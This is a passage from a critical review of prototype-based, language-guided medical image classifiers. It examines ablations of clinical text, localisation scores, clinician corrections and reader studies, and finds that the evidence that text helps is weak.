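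Their chest X-ray experiment shows another limit of naming prototypes after training. They used 28,878 X-rays, one per patient, with 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing, and checked whether any single prototype captured one of 23 characteristics, including 14 disease-related labels. Single prototypes captured only sex (AUC 0.88), age group (0.79) and the presence of a pacemaker (0.78). None captured a disease-related label, although the scores from all the prototypes together predicted pleural effusion with an AUC of 0.80. A naming model that had to choose the closest disease would still have given all 100 prototypes disease names. A classifier trained to diagnose disease would probably have more prototypes that match diseases, but the developer cannot assume this.

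Weng and colleagues suggest that other prototype networks could use their visualisation method. For a medical classifier, this would require a generator that responds to the classifier's own prototype scores. It would also have to change one sign without adding others that often accompany it, for example adding a pacemaker without enlarging the heart.

### Comparing images within a diagnosis

Developers can compare real images that score high and low on the same pattern instead of using generated images. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) does this for a classifier that learns 144 visual concepts without text. These concepts are not strictly prototypes, because the system does not compare image patches with stored reference patterns. It groups the concepts into four to six axes, each with two opposite poles that favour different diagnoses. Each class score is exactly the sum of the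 evidence from the axes and a constant for that class.

After training their classifier, Huang and colleagues use a medical vision-language model to score how well each term in a fixed list matches each training image. Within one class, they compare the scores of images nearest one pole of an axis with the scores of images nearest the other. They keep a term only if the difference is statistically significant and appears again in validation images.

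Comparing images within a class makes the name given to an axis depend less on the diagnosis. Suppose one end of an axis contains mostly melanomas and the other mostly moles. Any phrase that the vision-language model associates with melanoma, including "irregular border", would match the first end better, even if the axis responded only to colour. Comparing melanomas with other melanomas removes much of this effect. ProtoMedAgent doesn't compare images within a class, so a statement on its card for an osteoporosis prototype may be typical of osteoporosis in general rather than specific to that prototype.

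Huang and colleagues checked some of the names against outside evidence. Dermatologists had marked five structures, such as pigment networks and globules, on 2,590 skin lesions. The team could check five axis names against these markings, and four matched. The result is encouraging but covers few names, and clinicians have not yet judged the names without knowing the expected answer.

The team also created a case with a known answer by drawing a green dot on 90 per cent of the melanomas in the training set and on 5 per cent of the other images. The classifier learned to rely on the dot, and most of the dot's evidence for melanoma ended up at one pole of one axis. The vision-language model ranked "a green dot" above every clinical term for that pole. When the team removed the axis, accuracy on images where the dot was misleading rose from 58 to 78 per cent, so the name referred to a feature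 that the classifier used.

But the procedure can choose only from its list. In an experiment about a green dot, the list included "a green dot", but nobody can list an artefact they haven't thought of. The naming model may also fail to recognise terms that are on the list. MedSigLIP, the model that Huang and colleagues used for bone-marrow cells, could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for cell appearance.

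The name can also depend on which images the developer compares. On chest X-rays, one axis mainly tracked whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or front to back. Hospitals often take front-to-back films at the bedside of sicker patients, so the model could be using beam direction as a shortcut. When the team looked only at back-to-front films, the best name for the same axis was "hyperinflation", meaning overexpanded lungs. A radiologist who saw only the second name would probably find the axis reassuring.

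ProtoMedAgent could adopt the same kind of comparison without retraining ProtoMedX. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its developers could compare those ProtoMedX rates most similar to a given prototype with those it rates least similar. They would keep a statement such as "the lower vertebrae look denser" on the card only if it applied more often to the most similar patients. Each remaining statement would then at least vary with ProtoMedX's similarity score, although it could still describe something that merely accompanies the feature ProtoMedX uses.

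## What the text adds to accuracy and localisation

Measuring what text contributes requires an ablation, in which the same system is trained with and without text and nothing else changes. GRAPE and MedCORE have both been tested this way. The gains from text are small, and GRAPE's are no larger than the variation between training runs.

### GRAPE on tuberculosis X-rays

Khanbayov and colleagues measure classification with macro-F1. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

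$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one run on TBX11K, GRAPE labelled 192 test images as active tuberculosis, and 182 of those labels were correct. The test set has 200 images of active tuberculosis, so precision was 0.948, recall was 0.910 and F1 was 0.929. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes (healthy, sick without tuberculosis, and active tuberculosis), so active tuberculosis counts for a third of the score although it makes up only a ninth of the 1,800 test images.

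The pointing game measures localisation on 207 image-finding pairs. A random point would fall inside the expert's box about 6 per cent of the time, giving a score of 0.06.

Training also involves chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, and a different seed produces a somewhat different network. Khanbayov and colleagues trained each version with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation:

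| Text alignment | Task head | Macro-F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Linear (CSR) | 0.706 ± 0.059 | 0.077 ± 0.016 |
| Yes | Linear | 0.722 ± 0.032 | 0.097 ± 0.044 |
| No | Nonlinear | 0.845 ± 0.049 | 0.117 ± 0.045 |
| Yes | Nonlinear | 0.875 ± 0.020 | 0.087 ± 0.033 |

In the table, adding text raised macro-F1 by 1.6 points with the linear head and by 3.0 points with the nonlinear one, but three seeds are too few to separate these gains from chance when single runs vary this much. Switching from the linear to the nonlinear head raised macro-F1 by about 14 points without text and 15 with it.

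For localisation, text raised the pointing score by 0.020 with the linear head (about four more hits among the 207 pairs) but lowered it by 0.030 with the nonlinear head (about six fewer).

The nonlinear head is a useful check on how much of this is noise. It receives the prototype scores after GRAPE has computed the similarity maps, so it cannot change where a map peaks. Yet the version with the nonlinear head and no text scored 0.040 higher than CSR in the pointing game. Something else that varied between the runs must have caused that difference, which is larger than either difference associated with text.

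The version that Khanbayov and colleagues call GRAPE on this dataset is the one with the nonlinear head and no text alignment. They report that it localises findings 2.1 times as well as a concept bottleneck model, which scored 0.055, and PIP-Net, a prototype classifier that scored 0.053. Language cannot take credit for this advantage. The comparison is also less impressive than it sounds, because both rivals scored at about the level of random guessing. Over five seeds, the same text-free version scored 0.080 in the pointing game and CSR scored 0.094, with a p-value of 0.64. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.)

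The scores for each class suggest why text added so little. Over five seeds, CSR already reached an F1 of 0.93 for active tuberculosis, but only 0.63 for healthy patients and 0.62 for patients with other illnesses. The nonlinear head raised the last two to 0.84 and 0.83 and left active tuberculosis almost unchanged. GRAPE's three descriptions all concern forms of tuberculosis, so they gave no direct help in distinguishing healthy patients from those with other illnesses, which is where most of the errors occurred. A dataset with descriptions of the other illnesses would be a fairer test of what text can add.

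### The larger chest X-ray test

NIH ChestX-ray14 has 14 findings with labels, so there is more for the descriptions to distinguish. The task is to separate X-rays with no finding from those with any. Khanbayov and colleagues first ran their ablation on 20,000 images with a single seed:

| Text alignment | Task head | Macro-F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Linear (CSR) | 0.617 | 0.077 |
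| Yes | Linear | 0.586 | 0.074 |
| No | Nonlinear | 0.653 | 0.066 |
| Yes | Nonlinear | 0.714 | 0.064 |

Text lowered macro-F1 by about 3 points with the linear head and raised it by about 6 with the nonlinear one. If this difference were real, it would mean the nonlinear head could use something in the text-aligned prototypes that the linear head could not. Localisation was slightly worse with text for both heads.

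GRAPE's earlier advantage of almost 10 points over CSR disappeared in a stricter test. The team repeated the comparison with the full GRAPE, this time including text, using five seeds and a sample of 10,000 patients. They divided the data by patient, so no one's X-rays appeared in both the training and the test set. Otherwise, a network can score higher by recognising patients it has already seen. CSR scored 0.605 and GRAPE 0.603, with a p-value of 0.894.

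This second test changed the text and the head together. It showed no overall gain to attribute to the text, though a benefit from one change could in principle have cancelled out harm from the other. The five-seed test also did not measure localisation, because the team had no expert boxes for that run.

The appendix does little to change these findings. In one experiment, the team kept the text but replaced the image encoder with one already trained on chest X-rays. On TBX11K, the pointing score rose from 0.082 to 0.140, while macro-F1 fell from 0.900 to 0.826. This was a single run, but the change in localisation was larger than any the team observed from adding text. The image encoder's training may matter more for localisation than the text does.

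### MedCORE's ablation

The full MedCORE system has an average macro-F1 of 87.0 per cent over its skin, breast ultrasound and retina datasets. *MedCORE* reports how this changes when the developers remove one part at a time:

| Part removed | Average macro-F1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | – |
| Separate image regions for each criterion | 84.1 | 2.9 |
| Graph linking the criteria | 85.0 | 2.0 |
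| Combination of coarse and fine detail | 85.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting by uncertainty | 85.3 | 1.7 |
| Text alignment | 85.6 | 1.4 |
| Prototypes | 85.9 | 1.1 |

In MedCORE, text alignment and prototypes make the smallest differences, though they are the parts most relevant to language-guided prototypes. A 1.4-point difference could be due to chance: GRAPE's macro-F1 on NIH ChestX-ray14 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between seeds. MedCORE's results may be more stable, particularly since they are averaged over three datasets, but without repeated runs a reader cannot tell whether the difference is more than chance.

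The drops in the table add up to 10.8 points. Yet replacing the criteria with a single vector for the whole image causes a drop of only 3.4 points, even though it leaves most of these parts without a purpose. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the 1.4 points measure the effect of removing the text while keeping everything designed to work with it, not the text's share of the system's performance.

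This ablation also leaves much of MedCORE's language training in place, because every version uses BiomedCLIP's frozen image encoder, which was already trained with captions. Removing the alignment loss therefore tests only the five short descriptions for each dataset. The baselines give a rough idea of how much the earlier training helps. A vision transformer of the same design as BiomedCLIP's image encoder averaged 80.8 per cent, and BiomedCLIP itself averaged 83.9 when the team adapted all of it to the task. The 3.1-point difference is larger than the drop from removing the alignment loss. But BiomedCLIP was also trained on far more biomedical images, which could have helped even without captions.

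The drop of 2.9 points is only indirect evidence about localisation. It shows that classification improves when each criterion has its own attention map, but not that the map for "border irregularity" falls on the border. *MedCORE* reports no test of the maps against expert annotations, although the retina dataset IDRiD includes markings of typical lesions that would have allowed one for at least some criteria. Running this test with and without the text alignment would show whether the text improves localisation, which would be a stronger reason to include the descriptions than 1.4 points of macro-F1.

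### Plain classifiers and the meaning of accuracy

An ordinary ResNet-50 with a linear head and no prototypes or text scored 0.993 macro-F1 on TBX11K in one run. GRAPE, which uses the same kind of encoder, scored 0.845 without text and 0.875 with it. The difference comes mainly from training. GRAPE's encoder learns to recognise the labelled findings and then stays frozen while the task head learns the diagnosis, whereas the ordinary network's encoder learns the diagnosis directly. When Khanbayov and colleagues trained all parts of the text-free GRAPE together, it reached 0.990.

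All these scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same 1,800 images to choose the final version of the head and to test it. CSR's score of 0.706 also seems low beside the 94.4 per cent that Huy and colleagues reported for their own version, which had 14 findings instead of three. A gain over such a low baseline is weak evidence of what text would add to a system that already classifies well.

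MedCORE was more accurate than plain classifiers on its three datasets. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7 per cent and Swin-T, the best of the plain classifiers, 82.0. ProtoPNet, which uses no text, averaged 83.0. MedCORE averaged 85.6 even without the alignment loss, so neither the prototypes nor the criteria obviously reduced accuracy.

A more accurate model does not necessarily explain its predictions better. The ResNet-50 is the most accurate model on TBX11K but provides no explanation. GRAPE's nonlinear head raises macro-F1 by about 14 points, but it leaves every similarity map unchanged and makes the prototypes' contributions harder to read. Conversely, Huy and colleagues' CSR localised tuberculosis far better than ProtoPNet at almost the same macro-F1.

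Text can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its meaning. GRAPE's alignment loss pulls a finding's prototypes together, which restricts what the system can learn and could reduce overfitting. On TBX11K, scores varied less between seeds with text than without it, as expected from such a restriction, but three seeds are not enough to confirm this. Higher accuracy would make the system more useful, but a clinician would still not know whether a prototype named "cavitary lesions" responds to cavities.

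### When labels are scarce

Text should help most when there are few labelled images. Pathology is a good test because a microscope slide can contain billions of pixels and the label usually applies to the whole slide. With one labelled slide for each type of cancer, a network has almost no way to identify which of thousands of patches matter. A description such as "clear cytoplasm, prominent nucleoli" could help it find them.

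In *Libra-MIL*, Zhuang, Zhou and Wang tested a classifier with both visual and text prototypes on kidney, lung and breast cancer slides. A language model writes descriptions of relevant cells and tissues, and the embeddings of these descriptions initialise the text prototypes. The system weights each patch by comparing it with both kinds of prototype. A second set of descriptions, of whole slides, guides the final summary.

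The appendix to *Libra-MIL* (2025) reports what happened on kidney cancer without the descriptions of cells and tissues. The figures are F1 scores in per cent, with standard deviations over five splits of the data:

| Labelled slides per class | With descriptions | Without descriptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 ± 12.6 | 56.1 ± 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 88.5 ± 5.3 | 84.3 ± 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 92.3 ± 1.4 | 90.7 ± 1.5 | 1.6 |

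The benefit shrinks as labels become more plentiful, as expected if text makes up for missing examples. However, the uncertainty is greatest where the benefit looks largest, because with one slide per class, the result depends heavily on which slide the team happened to draw.

Comparisons with text-free classifiers show the same trend. PAMIL, which uses only visual prototypes, scored 54.4 on kidney cancer with one slide per class, 8 points below the full Libra-MIL. With 16 slides, it scored 92.0, almost the same as Libra-MIL. On lung cancer with 16 slides, a text-free classifier without prototypes matched Libra-MIL at 90.4.

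These gains also seem to depend on the encoders. Libra-MIL normally uses CONCH, a vision-language model for pathology. When Zhuang and colleagues kept CONCH's text encoder but replaced its image encoder with that of UNI, a different pathology model, the F1 score on lung cancer with four slides per class fell from 81.1 to 71.5. Some of this drop may be due to the quality of UNI's features for the task, but the result fits the earlier argument that text guides an image model best when the two encoders were trained together.

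The ablation does not include mismatched descriptions, so part of the gain could come from having 46 extra prototypes rather than from what their descriptions mean. The text prototypes also change during training, so one that started as a description of a T cell may end up far from that phrase, and the F1 score would not show this.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) includes the missing control, though for a model without prototypes. It compares four kinds of prompt on two skin datasets and reports the percentage of correct diagnoses:

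| Text in the prompt | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Disease names only | 16.7 | 46.2 |
| Names with correct descriptions | 24.0 | 52.2 |
| Names with generic skin text of the same length | 16.7 | 36.4 |
| Names with descriptions of the wrong diseases | 12.7 | 15.6 |

The correct descriptions raised accuracy by 7.3 and 6.0 points, while generic text made no difference on the first dataset and lowered it on the second. This is good evidence that the meaning of clinical text can matter, unlike in the experiments on everyday photographs, where random words worked just as well. But the accuracies are low, and with labelled images, a simple linear classifier on the features of the model's own image encoder clearly outperformed the full vision-language model, even after the team had trained the full model on the same task.

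A similar control would suit prototype systems. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) describes one for detecting abnormalities in seven medical datasets. The control replaces all the descriptions for one dataset with those for another, so a brain scan might be compared with sentences about a different organ. According to the paper, the substitute text can also change the scale of the scores, so a drop in performance need not come entirely from the wrong meaning. The swap between findings suggested earlier for GRAPE would be a subtler test, because the organ and the type of scan would stay the same.

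### Whether text helps a system look in the right place

Text may help localisation when labels are scarce, but there is less evidence for this than for its effect on accuracy. *ViLa-MIL* (2025) compares heatmaps from two versions of a classifier on kidney cancer slides. The version given descriptions highlights the tumour better than the version given only the cancer names. The heatmaps are selected examples, so they do not show how often this difference occurs.

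*DualProtoSeg* (2025) reports results for a related task, outlining different tissues on a slide. With ten text prototypes for each tissue, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 71.13 per cent. Adding ten image prototypes for each tissue raised this to only 71.35 per cent. Text prototypes alone can evidently localise tissue fairly well. The image prototypes mostly added fine details, such as small fragments of dead tissue inside a tumour. Because the comparison starts with text prototypes, it does not measure how much they would add to image prototypes.

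Text can also direct a system away from relevant evidence. Bogahawatte, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning and Hierarchical Textual Guidance*, point out that some slide classifiers discard patches that match the descriptions poorly, in some cases more than 60 per cent of them. If the description omits a sign, the patches that show it may be lost before classification. Their system therefore gives more weight to patches that match the text but keeps the rest. The same precaution would make sense for prototypes, since a short phrase rarely covers every appearance of a finding.

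Localisation can also improve without text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross- and Intra-image Prototypical Learning for Multi-label Disease Diagnosis and Interpretation*, trained prototypes on pairs of images. A chest X-ray often shows several diseases at once, and the features shared by two patients with the same disease help to separate it from the others. Training also required the similarity maps to agree across altered versions of the same image. The system localised chest diseases better than other leading prototype and heatmap methods, without any clinical descriptions. A language-guided system should beat a baseline like this before its developers attribute good localisation to language.

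### New hospitals

Medical image classifiers often perform much worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data. Le and colleagues attribute this to differences in patients and equipment, and to networks that rely on features unrelated to disease. Clinical text could in principle help because the description of an effusion stays the same across hospitals, while the markers and image quality that a network might use as a shortcut vary.

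The best support for this idea comes from a system without prototypes, described in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024). The system is a concept bottleneck model whose findings come from medical documents. On two types of medical image, it was considerably more robust than black-box classifiers when the test images differed systematically from the training images. Unlike those classifiers, it both draws on medical text and has to base its predictions on named findings. The second difference could account for much of the benefit, and a plain prototype or concept model could offer the same benefit. The method also needs large collections of medical images with text, which limits its use for rare conditions.

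Neither GRAPE nor MedCORE has had a comparable test. GRAPE's evaluation divides NIH ChestX-ray14 by patient, so it only shows how the model performs on new patients from the same collection, and *MedCORE* leaves larger datasets from several centres to future work. There is also reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to these two models, because a concept bottleneck model has to predict from its findings, while the alignment losses in GRAPE and MedCORE do not ensure that a vector responds to the sign in its description.

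To test this directly, researchers could train three versions of the same system on data from one hospital, using correct descriptions, swapped descriptions or none, and evaluate them on data from another, repeating the experiment with several random seeds. If the version trained with correct descriptions performed better than the one trained with swapped descriptions, that would show that the meaning of the descriptions helped the system generalise to the new hospital.

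## What clinicians can do with named prototypes

Supporters of transparent systems argue that a doctor can do more with a match named "effusion" than with a bare diagnosis or an unnamed match. She can look for the effusion at the marked place and judge whether it fits the diagnosis. If it fits, she can use the same word in her report; otherwise, she can correct the finding and dispute the prediction for a specific reason. Borra and colleagues add that explanations let physicians notice when a network relies on an artefact. They also say that physicians remain accountable for the diagnosis but cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand.

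The argument is strongest for errors a doctor can see. Suppose a system diagnoses tuberculosis and points to a "cavity" that is really a ring formed by overlapping ribs. A radiologist who recognises the ribs has good reason to discount the diagnosis, whereas a probability of 0.9 would give her nothing to examine. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

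Researchers have tested some of these uses much more than others. Several teams have tested correction, though mostly with simulated doctors. No clinician judged whether Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' automatic reports were useful.

### Correcting a prediction in CSR

CSR lets a doctor intervene in three ways. Before anyone uses the system, she can look through its prototypes and delete bad ones. When it classifies a new image, she can reject a finding or draw boxes on the image.

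To reject a finding, the doctor looks at its best-matching prototype and tells CSR that the finding is absent. CSR then sets all the prototype scores for that finding to zero and recalculates the diagnosis. To draw a box, she marks an area as important or irrelevant without having to say what it contains. CSR multiplies every similarity map by a grid of weights:

$$A(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{inside a box marked important} \\ 0 & \text{inside a box marked irrelevant} \\ 0.2 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

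It first replaces negative similarities with zero, then takes the highest value of each map as usual. A box that marks a region as important weakens matches elsewhere but never strengthens a match. For example, suppose an effusion prototype matches the bottom of the left lung with a score of 0.9, and a nodule prototype matches the upper right lung with 0.6. If the doctor marks the upper right lung as important, the nodule score stays at 0.6, while the effusion score at the bottom of the left lung falls to 0.18.

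This can backfire if the system has found the right place but given it the wrong name. If CSR mistakes the nodule for a mass, the box preserves the score for "mass" and lowers competing scores, so the doctor should also reject "mass". Both kinds of correction can also give the task head lower scores than any it received in training, so a sensible correction may produce a strange diagnosis.

Huy and colleagues tested corrections on TBX11K with one medical student and one person without medical training, and asked for their help only when the probabilities of the two most likely classes differed by less than 0.3.

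| Correction | Made by | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.4 |
| Boxes | Person without medical training | 94.5 |
| Boxes | Medical student | 94.7 |
| Boxes | The dataset's expert annotations | 94.9 |
| Rejected findings | Medical student | 95.1 |
| Boxes and rejected findings | Medical student | 94.9 |

The largest gain is 0.7 points. CSR was already accurate, so there were few errors left to correct. Only one person filled each role, so the differences between the rows mean little. The experiment measured how much people could help the system, not whether the system helped the student diagnose tuberculosis.

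Deleting prototypes had a much larger effect. After a doctor reviewed the 1,400 prototypes and removed 14, CSR's score in the pointing game rose from 60.9 to 79.5 per cent, while macro-F1 fell from 94.4 to 94.0. Removing so few can matter this much because the test uses only the prototype that contributes most to each prediction, and a few bad ones may dominate many predictions. Huy and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain the original system's slightly higher accuracy.

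This is good evidence for named prototypes, even though it comes from one doctor and one dataset. A reviewer can spot a prototype that highlights a marker in the corner of the film without knowing the prototype's name, but she can't see that a "nodule" prototype is wrongly highlighting a normal blood vessel unless she knows it is supposed to show a nodule. CSR gets these names from labels, so text would improve on them only if it added information that the word "nodule" doesn't give the reviewer.

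### GRAPE's warning about a mismatched box

Doctors make mistakes too, and a system that accepts every correction will accept the wrong ones. In GRAPE, the doctor draws a box and names the finding inside it, and the system warns her if its own prototypes favour a different finding. Let $\mu_k(a,b)$ be the average similarity between the patch at $(a,b)$ and the 100 prototypes for finding $k$. GRAPE averages this over the patches in the box $B$:

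$$\bar{s}_k(B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(a,b) \in B} \mu_k(a,b)$$

The finding with the highest average is the dominant one. If the doctor has named another finding, $k^*$, GRAPE warns her when the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.05:

$$\max_k \bar{s}_k(B) - \bar{s}_{k^*}(B) > 0.05$$

If a clinician labels a box "nodule", and the averages are 0.42 for nodule and 0.55 for effusion, the gap of 0.13 triggers a warning. The calculation requires prototypes grouped by finding but no text embeddings. CSR could use the same check, because its prototypes also have names.

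Khanbayov and colleagues tested the check by replacing some of the labels on expert boxes with wrong ones. By default, a filter cancels a warning if the prototypes for the doctor's finding differ too much in how well they match the box. With a stricter filter, the check raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

| Dataset | Setting | Errors caught (%) | False alarms on correct boxes (%) |
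|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K | No filter | 88.7 | 21.7 |
| TBX11K | Default filter | 85.1 | 16.4 |
| TBX11K | Stricter filter | 55.7 | 7.7 |
| TBX11K | Strictest filter | 44.5 | 3.4 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | No filter | 92.1 | 73.1 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Strict filter | 20.1 | 5.4 |

GRAPE's main result is that it detects 85.1 per cent of mislabelled boxes, but its false-alarm rate of 16.4 per cent is high if doctors rarely mislabel a box. If they mislabelled 50 boxes in 1,000, GRAPE would catch about 43 of these errors and raise about 156 false alarms, so nearly four in five warnings would be wrong. At the strictest setting, it would catch 22 errors and raise 32 false alarms. Khanbayov and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate falls sharply at realistic false-alarm rates, and that only a user study could show how often doctors and the system would disagree. They also chose the default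 filter using the same 207 boxes they tested it on, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new images.

The TBX11K test is also easier than it looks, because a rule that ignores the image can do almost as well. Of the 207 boxes, 164 show active tuberculosis, 43 show healed tuberculosis, and none show the third finding, "pulmonary tuberculosis". A rule that warns the doctor whenever she names anything except active tuberculosis would raise a false alarm on each of the 43 healed cases, or 20.8 per cent of the correctly named boxes. If the simulation picks each of the two wrong labels equally often, the rule would catch about 89.6 per cent of the errors. GRAPE without its filter catches slightly fewer errors and raises slightly more false alarms.

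An even simpler rule would warn only when the doctor names "pulmonary tuberculosis". Under the same assumption, it would catch half of the errors with no false alarms, which is better than GRAPE's strictest setting. Warning about every "pulmonary tuberculosis" label and a random share of the "healed" ones could catch about 81 per cent of the errors at GRAPE's default false-alarm rate. Most of the 85 per cent can therefore be caught without knowing what is in the box. Khanbayov and colleagues do not report such baselines. A convincing test would need a dataset in which every finding is common enough that the label alone does little to predict whether it is wrong.

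### Adding a finding from a description or one image

A hospital may want a system to recognise a finding that the developers left out. To add it, GRAPE encodes a description of the finding, places 100 prototypes around the resulting text anchor with a little random variation, and adjusts them using whatever labelled images are available. The encoder and all the other prototypes stay the same.

To test this, Khanbayov and colleagues erased the prototypes for a finding GRAPE was trained to classify, then tried to rebuild them from zero, one, five or 20 labelled images. This is easier than adding a new finding, because the encoder had already been trained on all the labelled examples of the original finding.

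For effusion on NIH ChestX-ray14, new prototypes learned from one labelled image scored 0.072 in the pointing game. Prototypes learned from the full training set scored the same, and pointing at random would score about 0.073. In a second run, the scores were 0.039 with one image and 0.051 with full training. Both runs measured only whether the prototypes pointed to the right place, not whether GRAPE could use them to detect an effusion.

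The first effusion run started from a random vector instead of a description because the software had loaded GRAPE without its text component. A separate experiment on TBX11K compared the text anchor with a random vector before GRAPE had received any labelled images of the erased finding. For active tuberculosis, the text anchor scored 0.085 and the random vector 0.098. For healed tuberculosis, the text anchor scored 0.047 and the random vector zero, but 0.047 is only two hits among 43 boxes.

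Adding a finding also affected the rest of the system. In the second effusion run, macro-F1 for the overall diagnosis fell from 0.602 to 0.578 with one labelled image and to 0.535 with five, then rose to 0.587 with 20. The dominant finding changed in 19 to 46 per cent of the boxes drawn for other findings. Because the warning about mismatched boxes depends on the dominant finding, GRAPE could flag boxes it had previously accepted after a hospital added effusion.

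The revised abstract, from November 2026, acknowledges that the effusion result did not recur, that the experiments covered only localisation, and that the warning becomes much less sensitive at realistic false-alarm rates. But it still says that GRAPE can add a finding from a single image because of its alignment with clinical text, and the comparison with random vectors does not support that explanation.

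### Names from expert labels

Developers can also name prototypes by asking specialists to rate the appearance of every training image. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) uses CT scans of lung nodules that up to four radiologists had rated for malignancy and for eight visual attributes, including roundness, margin sharpness and spiculation. Each attribute has its own prototypes for each rating. For a new nodule, Proto-Caps finds the nearest prototype for every attribute, takes the attribute's score from that prototype's label, and predicts malignancy from the eight prototype vectors. The user might see "marked spiculation" beside a real nodule that radiologists had rated that way, and the malignancy prediction depends on that prototype.

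Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, replaced the underlying network with a vision transformer and called the new system HierViT. It normally predicts malignancy from the new image's own attribute vectors and shows the nearest prototypes only as illustrations. The team also tested a version that predicts from the prototypes, so the examples it shows are ones it actually used. Malignancy accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.8 to 94.4 per cent, but spiculation accuracy fell from 90.8 to 86.0 per cent.

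| System and images | Expert labels | Attribute accuracy (%) | Diagnosis accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Caps, lung nodules | 8 attributes | 86.7 to 99.4 | 93.1 |
| HierViT, lung nodules | 8 attributes | 90.8 to 99.8 | 94.8 |
| HierViT, skin lesions | 7 criteria | 59.2 to 87.6 | 76.5 |

The lung results look better partly because the measure is lenient. A rating counts as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' rating, so on a five-point scale a system that always answered 3 would be counted as correct whenever the radiologists' rating was 2, 3 or 4. The skin measure requires the exact category, and HierViT was wrong about dots and globules in about two out of five lesions. Expert labels give "dots and globules" a clear meaning in training, but the system can still apply the name to the wrong lesion.

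These labels are expensive because only specialists can provide them, but Proto-Caps seems to need few. Its malignancy accuracy was 92.3 per cent with attribute ratings for only 1 per cent of the training samples (190), compared with 93.1 per cent with all the ratings. Its average attribute accuracy was higher with 1 per cent of the ratings (94.0 per cent) than with all of them (92.2 per cent). Extra ratings should not make a system worse at predicting them, so the lenient measure may be missing real differences. HierViT's average attribute accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with all the ratings to 92.7 per cent with 10 per cent of them.

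Proto-Caps still reached 92.4 per cent accuracy for malignancy without any attribute ratings. These labels therefore add little accuracy, and their main use is to name the prototypes. Text could in principle provide the names with less labelling effort, but GRAPE needs labels as well as text, and nobody has checked the names in MedCORE, which doesn't need labels.

Gallée, Beer and Götz also tested the effect of correcting wrong attributes in HierViT. The system replaces the attribute's vector with a typical prototype for the correct rating and predicts malignancy again. Correcting the attributes one after another raised malignancy accuracy from 94.8 to 95.6 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from the first three. The experiment used the dataset's labels, not a doctor, to find and fix every error, so 95.6 per cent is an optimistic estimate of what a user could achieve.

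Corrections could matter much more for particular patients. When HierViT got the calcification rating wrong, its malignancy prediction was correct only 52.6 per cent of the time. A radiologist who noticed that error would have good reason to distrust the prediction, whether or not she corrected it.

### Studies with doctors

Reader studies, in which doctors diagnose images with different kinds of help, are rare for prototypes. Among the papers that Le and colleagues analysed, only two tested the explanations with people, and one of those is the CSR experiment with a medical student. Le and colleagues recommend testing whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone. This is a stricter test than whether explanations increase trust, because trust helps patients only when the system is right. A systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence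 Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested Proto-Caps with six radiologists, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. Each radiologist judged the malignancy of 36 lung nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only the system's prediction, for another 12 they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. The team chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong.

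The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the prediction was correct, but least accurate with it when the prediction was wrong. Attribute scores alone made little difference to their accuracy on wrong predictions. Explanations barely changed their confidence in correct predictions, but their confidence in wrong ones tended to rise as the explanations became more detailed. The prototypes therefore made the system more persuasive without helping the radiologists tell when it was wrong. Yet five of the six said the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes.

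The study is too small to be conclusive. It tested each kind of explanation on only six correct and six wrong predictions, and the nodules differed between the groups, so harder cases could explain some of the effect. The radiologists also saw single slices instead of the full scans they normally use, which may have made them more willing to follow the system. And Proto-Caps is wrong far less than half the time, so in practice the benefit on correct predictions would count for more. Even so, Gallée and colleagues, who developed Proto-Caps, recommend in their 2025 paper using it mainly during development and testing, and in the clinic as a warning system that intervenes only when it suspects a radiologist has missed a cancer.

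Prototypes without names have not clearly helped either. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and matching prototypes.

| Help available | Average error (days) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
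|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 3.18 |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 | 3.33 |
| Model's estimate and prototypes | 14.3 | 3.39 |

The estimate helped a great deal. The prototypes reduced the error by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and some participants did worse with them. Confidence rose slightly but statistically significantly, while trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

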